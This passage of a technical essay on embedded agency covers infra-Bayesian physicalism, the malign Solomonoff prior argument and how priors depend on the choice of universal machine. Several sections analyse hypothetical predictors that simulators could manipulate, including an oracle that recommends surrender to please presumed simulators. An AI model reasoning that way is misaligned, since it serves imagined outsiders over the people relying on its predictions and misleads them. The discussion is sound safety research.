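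This removes less of the bridge than it seems to, because the agent's source code now does part of what the bridge did. The code adds nothing to the length of any hypothesis, since the agent takes it as given, much as AIXI takes its input channel as given. But the code is the reason AIXI can't simply learn to reason this way, even though the Solomonoff prior dominates every computable prior. A program that reproduced the physicalist agent's predictions would have to contain that agent's code, and AIXI is incomputable, so it has no finite code to put there. Kosoy and Appel add that, conversely, an intelligent physicalist agent gives little weight to the idea that it stands outside the world.

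It makes no difference whether a universe runs $G$ on some input once or eighty times. Christiano held that a thicker computer counts for more. Kosoy instead argues that the number of copies isn't well defined, since it's unclear whether a computer that computes every byte twice runs one copy or two.

### Where the simplicity prior enters

The agent gives each hypothesis $\Theta_i$ a weight $\zeta_i$, and the weights sum to one. It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, discards the physical states, and combines the results. A policy $\pi$ then has the loss

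$$\max\Bigl\{\theta(L)\ :\ \theta\in\sum_i\zeta_i\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i),\ \theta\text{ consistent with }\pi\Bigr\}$$

The agent must work out which computations each hypothesis implies before it mixes the hypotheses. Suppose that under one hypothesis the lamp shows the bit, and under another it shows the opposite. Each hypothesis implies that the machine computes the bit. If the agent first mixed them with equal weight, the lamp would be on with probability 1/2 whatever the bit was, and the program would no longer seem to be running.

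Kosoy and Appel say the weights should come from a simplicity prior, but they left its definition as an open problem. Kosoy suggested to Filan that Solomonoff's construction could be repeated with machines that consult an oracle, leaving the oracle's answers undetermined. Each machine would then define a set of distributions instead of just one.

The agent chooses its whole policy in advance, so it never updates on its existence in the usual way, but its existence still matters to its choice. If it cares only about its own experiences, it can ignore any universe where its program does not run, because no policy changes its loss there. Universes that run it on every possible input also have little influence, because everything happens in them whatever it decides. Such an agent can therefore largely disregard the short program that runs all programs.

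Kosoy and Appel add another condition to make learning possible. They hold the agent to its policy on a given history only if the universe also ran $G$ at every earlier stage of that history, with the actions the history records. Without this condition, the agent would consider itself responsible for what it does when someone runs $G$ with false memories, and it could never rely on its own past. They call this definition tentative.

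### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, so a preference for a program not to run cannot affect the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent assigns a loss of 1 if a certain program runs and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, the program runs whatever the agent does, perhaps in some undiscovered detail of physics, so every policy has a loss of 1. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that the agent acts as if additional running programs could never increase its loss, a requirement they call the monotonicity principle.

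For example, take an agent that cares only about seeing a red room, $R$, or a green room, $G$. Its losses must satisfy

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(R)\ge L(R\text{ and }G),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(G)\ge L(R\text{ and }G)$$

The agent can't regard the red room as worse than seeing nothing. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an additional copy of itself never makes things worse, however miserable the copy is. For an agent that cares about others, no world can be worse than no world at all. Most people would reject this, since they can imagine lives and worlds so full of suffering that nonexistence would be better.

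Kosoy and Appel find the result odd and offer several responses. They think the most plausible is that a perfect physicalist must obey the principle, but people are not perfect physicalists because evolution never required them to be. The formalism may also be flawed. Or an agent that seems to prefer death may be unsure that death is the end, and expect something better than the worst case to follow. The last response is to accept the principle. None of these gives someone who wants to prevent suffering a reason to stop wanting that. A year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

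She found a use for the principle in quantum mechanics. The proposal she outlined to Filan gives every measurable quantity a definite value with the usual quantum probability, but leaves the correlations between these values completely open. The worst case under the monotonicity principle is the one in which the fewest programs run. An observer then normally experiences only one outcome, so there is no multiverse of branches. She had only sketched the proof at the time. A later paper, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, works out examples and theorems but still describes the framework as "somewhat tentative".

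*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that worst-case reasoning may lead to the same trouble without the bridge transform. The essay assumes that each extra copy of the same suffering adds less badness than the one before. In its example, an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about anything it hasn't observed, so it supposes that the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of people suffering in exactly this way, and that one more would add almost no badness. It doesn't suppose that the quarks contain ice creams, because that would be good. It therefore creates and tortures the person so that the child gets the ice cream.

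One reply in the comments is that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything at all to be happening out of sight. Infra-Bayesian physicalism allows this because of how it treats more detailed descriptions of the same world, but other infra-Bayesian hypotheses need not. The reply seems correct, since an agent whose hypotheses specified what quarks contain would have no reason to imagine torture there. But the objection still applies to the 2021 theory, in which the agent cannot be certain about what is out of sight.

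### A version without monotonicity

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a revision that removes the principle, with mathematics by Kosoy. Its "conservative" bridge transform keeps only the contributions from the original transform that leave as much of the table open as possible, plus those obtained from them by mixing and by the replacements in the definition. In the lamp world, every remaining complete distribution gives the program a probability of exactly 0.7 of running. A program now runs only as far as the physics requires, so the agent can be confident that some programs are not running, and can prefer that they not run.

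The revised theory still restricts what an agent may believe. If the physical world leaves three tables open under a hypothesis, that hypothesis must allow each of the three to be true. An agent therefore can't be sure that 7×9 is 63 in a universe where nothing computes 7×9. The 2025 paper proves that mixtures of acceptable hypotheses are acceptable, and that the new transform can produce every acceptable hypothesis.

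A drawback of the conservative transform is that a more precise belief can allow a possibility that a vaguer one excluded, which can't happen with the original transform. Suppose a world has one physical state and one program, whose output is 1 or 2. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the program is not running. If the agent then narrows its belief to the output 1, the transform implies that the program is running. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 but set it aside because they expected this behavior to interfere with learning.

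Nobody has shown whether probabilities are enough, since neither version of the theory has an account of learning. The 2021 theorems cover finite collections of programs and states over a finite span of time. Some show that when the world consists of a separate agent and environment, and the agent does not simulate itself, the new theory gives each policy the same loss as the old one. None shows that a physicalist agent learns which universe it is in, or how quickly. Kosoy expects at least a simple learning result for agents that can find this out by a harmless experiment. She also thinks that part of the monotonicity principle will survive as a limit on learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one is not.

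## Could the simplest hypothesis be that someone is simulating the agent's observations?

A program counts as a hypothesis in the Solomonoff prior if it prints the agent's observations, whatever else it computes. One such program might describe the agent's own universe and specify where the agent's sensor is. Another might describe an unrelated universe whose inhabitants work out what the sensor will record and write the result where the program reads its output. In 2016 Christiano argued that programs of the second kind may receive most of the prior's weight whenever someone uses it for an important prediction. The inhabitants could predict correctly for years and then falsify the one prediction that mattered to them. He calls a prior with this weakness "malign".

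*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the idea with a version of Python in which programmers must type every character of a command ten times, except for text inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add one command, with its characters repeated, that runs it. Similarly, to predict what a person will type next, a program could simulate the person, the Earth, the whole universe, or a different universe in which someone simulates ours. The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so the simulation that needs the most computation could still have the shortest program.

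### What the simulators would need

The argument requires universes that are simple to describe and eventually produce intelligent life. Xu roughly estimates the length of such a description for the Game of Life. In a compact programming language, the rules take about 4 bytes, a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square of cells takes another 8, and a rule for reading the output takes 2. Xu rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The figure for the rules comes from real programs, but the figure for the starting pattern is a guess, because nobody knows whether any of the $2^{64}$ patterns in such a square leads to intelligent life.

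The inhabitants must also realise that they can affect the prior. Christiano imagines a civilisation that discovers its physics could be run by a Turing machine with 22 states. It has simulated a vast number of other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million defines simplicity with Turing machines. It infers that events in its own universe influence the predictions of anyone who uses a prior that defines simplicity this way.

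The inhabitants can use this influence only if they control what their program prints. The program includes a rule for reading bits out of their universe, such as "report this cell every million steps", and the shortest rules have the most weight. Inhabitants who understand their physics can list the short rules and arrange the places those rules read so that the program prints what they want. One objection is that a short rule would start reading long before life evolved and print bits that nobody controlled. Xu replies that some very large numbers have short descriptions, so specifying a late starting time need not take many bits. A program that reads a camera on Earth also has to specify when to start.

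Finally, singling out the agent's observations from everything else the inhabitants could print must take few bits. If the inhabitants picked at random from all the places in all simple universes, the indirect program would always be longer than the direct one. It would have to specify the agent's universe and location in full, as the direct program does, and the simulators' universe as well.

### The anthropic update

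The simulators can save bits because they care only about sequences that affect a decision. They ignore the interiors of stars and consider only sensors whose data someone gives to a predictor that uses this prior for something important. Christiano calls this restriction the anthropic update, and the plain prior doesn't make it. Wyeth (2025) points out in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that nothing in the prior favours the hypothesis that a computer is running the predictor, so a stream of data from inside a dust cloud is as good a candidate as one from a robot's camera.

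We can write the comparison in bits. Suppose the direct description of the agent's observations takes $D$ bits, and sequences that matter in this way have a share $2^{-b}$ of the total weight of all direct descriptions. Simulators who choose only among those sequences, in proportion to their weights, pick the agent's with probability $2^{-D}/2^{-b}=2^{b-D}$. If it takes $a$ bits to specify their universe, its output rule and their decision to take part, the indirect hypothesis has the weight

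$$2^{-a}\times2^{\,b-D}=2^{-(D+a-b)}$$

The simulation hypothesis therefore outweighs the direct hypothesis exactly when $b$ is greater than $a$. The complexity of the agent's own universe cancels out because both hypotheses have to account for it.

The table is illustrative. The 16,000 bits for physics are Hutter's lower guess, the 800 are the earlier estimate for coordinates in the visible universe, and the 128 are Xu's figure. Xu also guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits a given group of simulators, which saves them 20 to 30 bits. The 7 bits come from Christiano. If a civilisation has only a 1 per cent probability of making the attempt, its weight falls by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. The other numbers are invented.

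| Part of the hypothesis | Direct | Through simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators' universe and output rule | 0 | 128 |
| Their decision to take part | 0 | 7 |
| Agent's universe | 16,000 | 15,970 |
| Location of the sensor | 800 | 100 |
| How to read the sensor | 1,000 | 50 |
| Total | 17,800 | 16,255 |

With these numbers, the simulators are ahead by 1,545 bits. Almost all of their advantage comes from locating and reading the sensor, because they can use their intelligence to recognise a camera, while the direct program needs explicit instructions. Xu's own factors would not be enough, since a billionth for the version of the prior and a thousandth for the importance of the decision save about 40 bits, compared with 128 for the Game of Life universe.

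Xu instead compares the few hundred bytes needed to specify a universe of simulators with the observations that precede an important decision, which contain at least a megabyte of information. The few hundred bytes seem negligible beside that megabyte, but the comparison is misleading because a direct hypothesis must account for the same megabyte. The odds depend only on the difference in description length between the two hypotheses.

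Christiano also argues that evidence will tend to favour the simulators. Let $q$ be the true distribution of the sequences that people give to important predictors, and $r$ any other distribution. Then

$$\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)\ \ge\ \sum_x q(x)\log r(x)$$

so on average no hypothesis gets a better score than one that samples from $q$. Simulators who knew $q$ would therefore lose no ground to any rival until they chose to deviate. But they have to estimate $q$ from inside their own universe, and their errors would cost them weight.

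### Can a short program make the same update?

Michael Cohen suggests in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that an ordinary program could restrict itself to sequences that matter without simulating anyone who cares about them. His program samples hypotheses from the prior but keeps only those that resemble the data of an important decision-maker. It makes the anthropic update and has no motive to deceive anyone.

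In the illustration, suppose such a program needs $r$ bits to recognise an important predictor's sensor. It makes the same savings as the simulators without having to describe their universe, so its total is $16{,}120+r$ bits. The simulator hypothesis is shorter only if $r$ is more than 135. The comparison now depends on whether defining "a sequence that matters to someone using this prior" takes fewer bits than describing a universe in which intelligent beings discover that concept for themselves, and the size of the anthropic update no longer affects it.

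Christiano expects the definition to be longer. The definition has to describe the prior in the prior's own language, and he says that even simple interpreters are much longer than the simplest universes written in the same language. Cohen replies that an awkward language makes both life and computation harder to produce, and that universes that give rise to simple computations are at least as common as those that give rise to life. Nobody has measured either length. Christiano has nevertheless put a significant probability on malign hypotheses outweighing the true one by a factor of $2^{100}$ or more.

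### Do the simulators know what they are printing?

Cohen also thinks the argument understates how hard it is for the simulators to control their output. On a Turing machine, the instructions that run the universe are separate from those that write to the output tape, and the inhabitants can't see the tape. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, another runs exactly the same universe and writes a 0. In one of his examples, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The inhabitants then face $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Building a beacon at a conspicuous place doesn't help if conspicuous places are no more likely than others to affect the output.

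Also, inhabitants who think someone is already using their universe to make predictions have a reason to change nothing. Their output must have matched the data so far, or nobody would still be running them. They don't know how it matches, so any deliberate change might make it stop matching.

Christiano replies that a camera on Earth is also an arbitrary place to read from. If the physics were the Game of Life, a data file would be a pattern of magnetisation on part of a moving hard drive, and a program would need a lot of extra code to find it. The inhabitants can ignore rules for reading data that they can't affect, and write the same message where many other rules would read it, for example in star-sized clumps of matter or in the highest-energy events in the universe. He believes the rules they can affect far outnumber those that read any particular camera.

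Both points seem right, but they concern the lengths of different programs. Cohen's 127 bits belong in $a$, where they would double the simulators' overhead in the illustration. Christiano's reply is about how many bits a direct program needs to read an unhelpful camera. If it needs 1,000 bits, the simulators can guess and still have the shorter program, but if a short rule happens to pick out cameras, guessing makes their program longer than the direct one.

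Wyeth lists further requirements. The simulators' universe must produce life fairly early, because very late times may take many bits to specify, and the inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes. They also need enough computing power to run the simulations, and the agent must be able to reason about them. Each condition that only some universes meet reduces the total weight, although a condition that one in a thousand meets is equivalent to adding only about ten bits to the hypothesis's length.

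In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions the argument's assumption of a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. Simulators in a computable universe can't compute the Solomonoff prior, so they would have to approximate it, and the approximation might contain other simulators who rely on a still cruder one. One reply is that different algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, so one that predicts well may take far less computation than the search that found it. This makes the gap plausible in general, but it doesn't establish that anyone could anticipate an incomputable prior's predictions accurately enough to exploit them.

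### Rivals and further evidence

Many groups of simulators might want to influence the same decision. If half want the agent to expect a 1 and half a 0, their efforts might cancel, and if they foresaw this they might not try. Xu answers that a prior that falls exponentially with description length may leave one simple universe with most of the influence. Simulators in a hundred equally simple universes could also agree to each act with a probability of 1 per cent.

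Even if the rival simulators' biases cancelled, the agent's predictions would not be accurate. Suppose the direct hypothesis assigns probability 0.99 to a 1, but the simulators have nearly all the weight, split evenly between predicting 0 and 1. The agent's forecast is then close to one half, and most of the information in the direct hypothesis is lost. The reply works only if all simulators stay out because they expect a stalemate, but then any group that did take part would face no competition.

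Another reply is that a program that predicts correctly up to some step and then deviates seems to need extra bits for the deviation, as in Bensinger's argument about programs that end in death. But the program here needs no instruction to deviate, because the inhabitants decide to deviate, and the laws of their universe, which the program already contains, produce that decision.

Experience counts against hypotheses in which the simulators interfere. If the simulators have a 10 per cent chance of interfering at each important moment, the odds against such a hypothesis rise by a factor of 1/0.9, or 0.15 bits, each time one passes normally. An agent that began with the 1,545-bit disadvantage in the table would need about 10,000 uneventful important moments to overcome it. Hypotheses in which the simulators never interfere keep their weight, but their predictions are correct.

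The convergence theorem gives a firmer limit. If the direct hypothesis takes 17,800 bits and is deterministic, the agent's total error is at most about 12,300, so it can assign the true observation a probability below one half fewer than 25,000 times. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one participant relies on such a bound for a version of the prior that limits running time. A critic answers that an agent controlling a hypothesis's predictions for its own aims can stay within the bound by making false predictions only when they matter. This seems correct, since the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur.

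Wyeth argues that the danger should still fade. He thinks of a pivotal moment as one with a short description, and the number of short descriptions is limited. Fewer than $2^{21}$ moments, about two million, can have descriptions of 20 bits or less, so they make up at most about 0.2 per cent of the first billion steps. As pivotal moments become rarer, the agent should learn that it isn't in a simulation of this type. He concedes that the description lengths grow very slowly, so the problem could affect the agent for many years.

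Dai had suggested a way for the simulators to avoid this loss. They can end a simulation soon after they interfere and start another from the agent's latest, undisturbed state. New simulations would then replace those that the agent's experience had ruled out. But repeating this indefinitely would still reduce the simulations' weight, because Kraft's inequality limits the total weight of the addresses of all the simulations in one universe to one, and later simulations have to share what the earlier ones left.

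### An inductor that knows it is a predictor

If the problem is a missing update, the natural fix is an embedded inductor that makes the update itself. Kosoy defends a version of this in a review of Xu's essay. She imagines a being that wakes in a chalk circle, summoned by seven wizards to save their world. It soon understands the laws of this world perfectly, but its hypotheses also have to explain its own observations, and the laws alone don't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. The hypothesis that simulators have chosen its point of view does explain this. The being concludes that it is in a simulation and sets out to please the simulators.

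In the story, the simulation hypothesis is simpler because it needs fewer bits to describe the bridge between the laws of nature and the being's experience, not because it needs fewer bits for the laws themselves. Kosoy therefore attributes the problem to Cartesian hypotheses, and expects it to affect any sufficiently intelligent Cartesian agent that favours simple explanations, even one with a speed prior. She told Filan that evolution and cosmology help to explain why we exist, whereas an agent that defines everything by its own experience can't make sense of the events that led to its existence.

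One repair she proposes is to let hypotheses refer to the agent's source code using few bits, so that "find where this code is running" becomes a short instruction. In the illustration, this reduces the number of bits needed to recognise the agent's sensor. If that number falls below 135, the direct hypothesis gets more weight than the simulation hypothesis. She aims to give the true hypothesis a weight comparable to that of the simulation hypotheses, so that the agent can notice when they disagree and act cautiously. She doesn't claim that the repair eliminates the simulation hypotheses.

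Her physicalist theory goes further, since its hypotheses describe a universe from outside and need no bridge. The agent gains nothing from a hypothesis that makes its point of view special. Kosoy also suspects that two physicalist agents with the same information would reach the same beliefs, unlike the summoned being and the milkmaid, but she hasn't proved it. Even if she is right, simulators could remain a problem. A very simple universe in which someone runs the agent's code on the agent's observations would satisfy the physicalist's test, with no extra bits needed to single out that computation. How much weight such a universe should get depends on unfinished parts of the theory, including its simplicity prior.

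*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that the update alone would not be enough. In its example, people use an inductor to predict what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Aliens could build many inductors of the same kind, give each the data that the people are likely to have, and follow it with a message of their own. An embedded inductor that treats itself as a random member of this group will predict the aliens' message. Ruling out simulations would not solve the problem, because the aliens could build real "zoo" Earths and interfere with the people in the rooms. If there were 999 zoo Earths for every natural one, the inductor would assign a 99.9 per cent probability to being in a zoo.

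That belief would not be a mistake if the zoos existed. A person on one of the thousand Earths with the same evidence should presumably believe it too. The plain Solomonoff prior does worse, because it can favour simulators merely for supplying the update it lacks. After the repair, the inductor's belief depends on how many simulators there probably are and how it divides its belief among copies.

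The essay considers giving more weight to natural Earths because they control more of the universe. But this requires knowing in advance which regions are important, and aliens could exploit any error by giving a zoo Earth control of a region that the inductor overvalues. A comment on the essay replies that an agent with the right values doesn't need to build this weighting into its beliefs. It can believe it is probably in a zoo and still act as though it were on the natural Earth, because its choices have larger effects there. This protects the agent's decisions, but people who ask the inductor only for a probability will still get the answer the aliens chose.

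### Is this just the simulation argument?

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument holds that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people like us, we are probably in one. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the malign prior adds little to it. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. They ask it whether, in ten years, their president will approve of going to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation or of giving in to its demands. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at a decisive moment takes few resources, so it is probably in a simulation. It estimates that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' and would show it an approving president only if it recommended surrender. It therefore predicts that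 the president will approve of surrender.

This story doesn't require a Solomonoff prior. The simulators can live in a universe like ours and gain weight by running many simulations, whereas in Xu's version a single simulation at a simple address may be enough. Matolcsi sees simplicity mainly as a way to make the probabilities well defined when there are infinitely many observers.

Dai's version of the argument connects the two. Suppose the agent's universe and the simulators' universe have the same laws $P$ but different starting conditions, $I_1$ and $I_2$. The real agent and a simulated one then have the description lengths

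$$K(P)+K(I_1\mid P)+K(\text{address of the agent's planet})$$

$$K(P)+K(I_2\mid P)+K(\text{address of the simulation})$$

with each address measured given the rest of its description. If the starting conditions are about equally complex and the addresses about equally long, neither has an advantage. A trillion matching simulations would then outweigh the real agent by a trillion to one. As with Sleeping Beauty, this depends on the location code. If the address is an index among simulations, a trillion of them require 40 more bits each and add nothing.

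Like Kosoy's summoned being, Matolcsi's oracle also holds a belief that other people have no reason to share. A farmer whose planet it has given away asks why anyone interested in oracles would simulate a farmer. The oracle accepts that this would be a good argument for the farmer, if he existed. Two reasoners in different positions can therefore agree about which simulations people run and still disagree about whether they are in one.

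In the discussion of Matolcsi's essay, sceptics object that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with anything, so an oracle can't infer what the simulators want. Matolcsi answers that the oracle needs only some information about which values are common, which a superintelligence could probably get. He thinks the general argument that we are in a simulation is fairly strong but has little confidence in the further step about the simulators' aims.

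Wyeth once held that if the Solomonoff prior gave high probability to a simulation, we should too, so the prior had no defect. In 2025 he changed his mind. A human reasoner already knows that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it. The Solomonoff prior treats this fact as a coincidence, so simulation hypotheses gain probability by explaining it. Wyeth compares this to a dualist who argues that she would probably have been a rock, not a thinking being, unless a thinking being had created the world. Matolcsi's reduction therefore seems right for a reasoner that has made the anthropic update, but it leaves out this error in the plain prior.

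Wyeth still guesses that the universal distribution is probably not malign in practice, because the simulators must meet so many conditions and the simulation hypothesis loses weight over time. He also notes that the argument may not apply to the approximations a real robot would have to use.

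## How much depends on the choice of programming language?

All the description lengths in the earlier sections depend on the choice of universal machine. The usual defence of this dependence is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. It limits how much two universal machines $U$ and $V$ can disagree:

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every string }x$$

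Here $K_U(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ on $U$, and $c$ depends on the two machines but not on $x$. The bound holds because $U$ can run any program for $V$ if an interpreter for $V$ comes first. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, a string's shortest program is at most 500 bits longer on $U$ than on $V$. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) describes the constant as the length of an interpreter.

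The theorem requires machines that can run one another's programs once a fixed prefix is added. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a machine that reads programs in unary notation, which writes the number $q$ as $q$ ones. This machine can run any program, but a 20-bit program could grow to about a million symbols, so no constant bounds the difference in length. Even for ordinary languages such as LISP and Python, the constant may be large, according to the notes.

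Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how much the choice of machine can matter. If $s$ is the result of a million coin tosses, it almost certainly has no short program on a natural machine, so its probability is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Another machine could print $s$ when its input is 0, and otherwise drop a leading 1 and run the rest as the natural machine would. This machine is also universal, but it gives $s$ a probability above one half.

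A pure sequence predictor can tolerate a moderate constant. By the convergence theorem, each extra bit in the description of a deterministic environment adds at most 0.69 to the predictor's total error, so a 500-bit interpreter adds at most about 350 over the whole future. This bound doesn't guarantee that early predictions are accurate. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) notes that the theorem gives no rate of convergence. For sequences of any fixed length, one can choose a universal machine whose prior distributes probability in almost any way.

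### Ten bits between two locations

Suppose a universe contains the agent's present experience at two places, A and B. On machine $U$, the shortest location program for each place takes 100 bits, so the agent gives each a probability of one half. Machine $V$ is the same except that it has a built-in instruction that shortens A's program by 10 bits. The odds become

$$\frac{2^{-90}}{2^{-100}}=2^{10}=1024$$

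and the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it is at A. A third machine with a similar instruction for B would make it equally sure that it is at B. All three machines satisfy the invariance theorem with small constants.

The difference can change what the agent does. Suppose pressing a button does 1 unit of good at A and 100 units of harm at B. An agent that uses $U$ expects to lose 49.5 units by pressing it, while one that uses $V$ expects to gain 0.9.

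If A and B later look different, the agent can tell where it is from one observation. An agent at B that used $V$ will have made one confident mistake, which is well within the error bound, but it may already have pressed the button. Repeated copying could correct the bias, because each time the agent found itself at B, a rule that treated both places equally would gain on $V$'s rule by a factor of about 500. The agent has no such chance to learn if the question arises only once.

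If A and B always look the same, no observation changes the odds between them. This doesn't matter to a pure predictor, since both hypotheses predict the same data, but an embedded agent may care which is true because its actions can have effects it never observes. Few of the questions about location in the earlier sections involve a wide margin. Ten bits were enough to settle Sleeping Beauty's answer, and the illustrative comparison between simulators and a short program depended on a difference of 135 bits, while even a modest interpreter could be longer than that.

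### Beliefs that the agent never tests

Even without copies or locations, a bad choice of machine can leave an agent with a false belief that it never tests. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct universal priors that do this to AIXI, and call these priors dogmatic.

Start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of zero forever once it deviates. The dogmatic prior is

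$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so $\xi'$ is a universal prior and comes from some universal machine.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so their relative weights never change and $\nu$ keeps a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore never deviates as long as the expected reward from following $\pi$ under $\xi$ is more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99 per cent sure that leaving its routine will bring no further reward, so it will stick to a routine that earns only 2 per cent of the possible reward.

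In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this failure, because later punishment can't deter it.

The dogmatic machine need not be very different from an ordinary one. Running ordinary programs on it takes at most $\lceil\log_2(1/\varepsilon)\rceil$ extra bits, which is 7 in the example. Running its programs on the ordinary machine requires an interpreter that specifies the ordinary machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. This interpreter is also short if the routine $\pi$ is simple, such as doing nothing. A constant that would barely affect a predictor is therefore enough to fix an agent's behaviour permanently.

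Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. The machine uses the first $m$ bits of every program to alter the agent's actions, flipping the action at each step where the corresponding bit is 1. Under the prior, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the environment receives a random action whatever the agent chooses, and every policy looks equally good.

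*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, even though AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy whichever universal Turing machine it uses.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than seems best given its beliefs. An agent called BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible from the situations it reaches, whichever machine defines its prior. But it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and like Self-AIXI with random actions, it can count as optimal even after it enters a trap. For an agent that can lose its body, independence from the machine does not seem worth that risk.

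### Convergence or computability

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior usually answer the charge that it is arbitrary by appealing to convergence. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other up to a constant factor, so they agree about which events have probability zero. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that their predictions merge as the data accumulate, with probability one according to either prior. Critics also object that no program can compute the prior, and defenders reply that a program can approximate it, for instance by searching for short programs for only a fixed time.

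The philosopher Neth argues that these two answers conflict. An approximation an agent can use is computable, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and then the merging theorem does not apply to them.

More data can push two priors toward maximal disagreement, even when both are very simple and computable. One example pairs Laplace's rule with a prior that puts half its weight on the sequence 010101... and half on Laplace's rule. If the data keep alternating, the second prior's probability that they always will approaches one. Laplace's rule still gives the endless pattern probability zero, and its probability for each next digit stays near one half. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved more generally that if one prior gives positive probability to something to which another gives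 probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to their disagreement becoming maximal.

One could accept only approximations that agree about which events are impossible, but they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption the Solomonoff prior was supposed to avoid.

Another reply is that the agent's real beliefs are given by the Solomonoff prior, and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, because such an agent can represent and act on only what it computes. This doubt seems especially strong for an embedded agent, whose beliefs are states of its hardware. So a defender has to give up either convergence between machines or the claim that an agent could use the prior. Even if a defender could keep both, convergence wouldn't settle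 the odds between A and B, because it concerns only predictions of data.

### Choosing a simple machine

The obvious response is to use a simple machine and reject contrived ones. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that two universal machines that encode other machines in the same way must behave identically, so choosing a machine means choosing an encoding. They think it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is.

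Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that an agent can't choose a programming language from experience alone. They consider a function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, that maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Both $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fit these values equally well, but at zero the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. The first is the obvious guess, but the second would be simpler in a language that had a short name for it.

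Past success at learning does not help with new problems unless we already assume something about how they resemble past ones. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures that each compute a fixed function, and an environment that kills every creature that gives a wrong answer. If all functions are equally common at the start, the survivors of three tests do no better than chance on the fourth.

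One could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine each have a short interpreter for the other. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

Müller expected unnatural machines to be hard for other machines to emulate, and he tried to use this to measure how natural a machine is. His natural machine needs the million bits of $s$ as input to emulate the contrived one, whereas the contrived one needs only one extra bit to emulate the natural one. He therefore considered a random walk that starts at one universal machine and feeds it coin flips. After each flip, the walk moves to the machine that the current one becomes after reading that bit, provided the new machine is also universal. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the fraction of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was.

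He proved that no such stable distribution exists. In some sequences of machines, each machine emulates slightly modified copies of itself, like a computer virus, with a probability that rises towards one, so the walk may follow the sequence forever. Restricting the set of machines can produce a stable distribution, but then one must choose the set, and relabelling all the outputs gives another set that is equally justified.

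Müller thinks every attempt to eliminate the constants will run into this problem of labels. For instance, a description of a gas can list the positions of its particles before or after their velocities. Similarly, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that its agents' predictions depend on how they encode actions and percepts as bits. Choosing a simple machine may be sensible, but it relies on a judgement of simplicity that the theory was supposed to supply.

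Müller adopted a more cautious policy for his theory of observer states, accepting only conclusions that hold for every universal machine. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) consider someone who expects computers to simulate many altered copies of her. On this theory, she should choose a prior well in advance, keep the same machine throughout, and expect the futures that are easiest to compress. The theory doesn't give her exact probabilities of becoming one copy or another.

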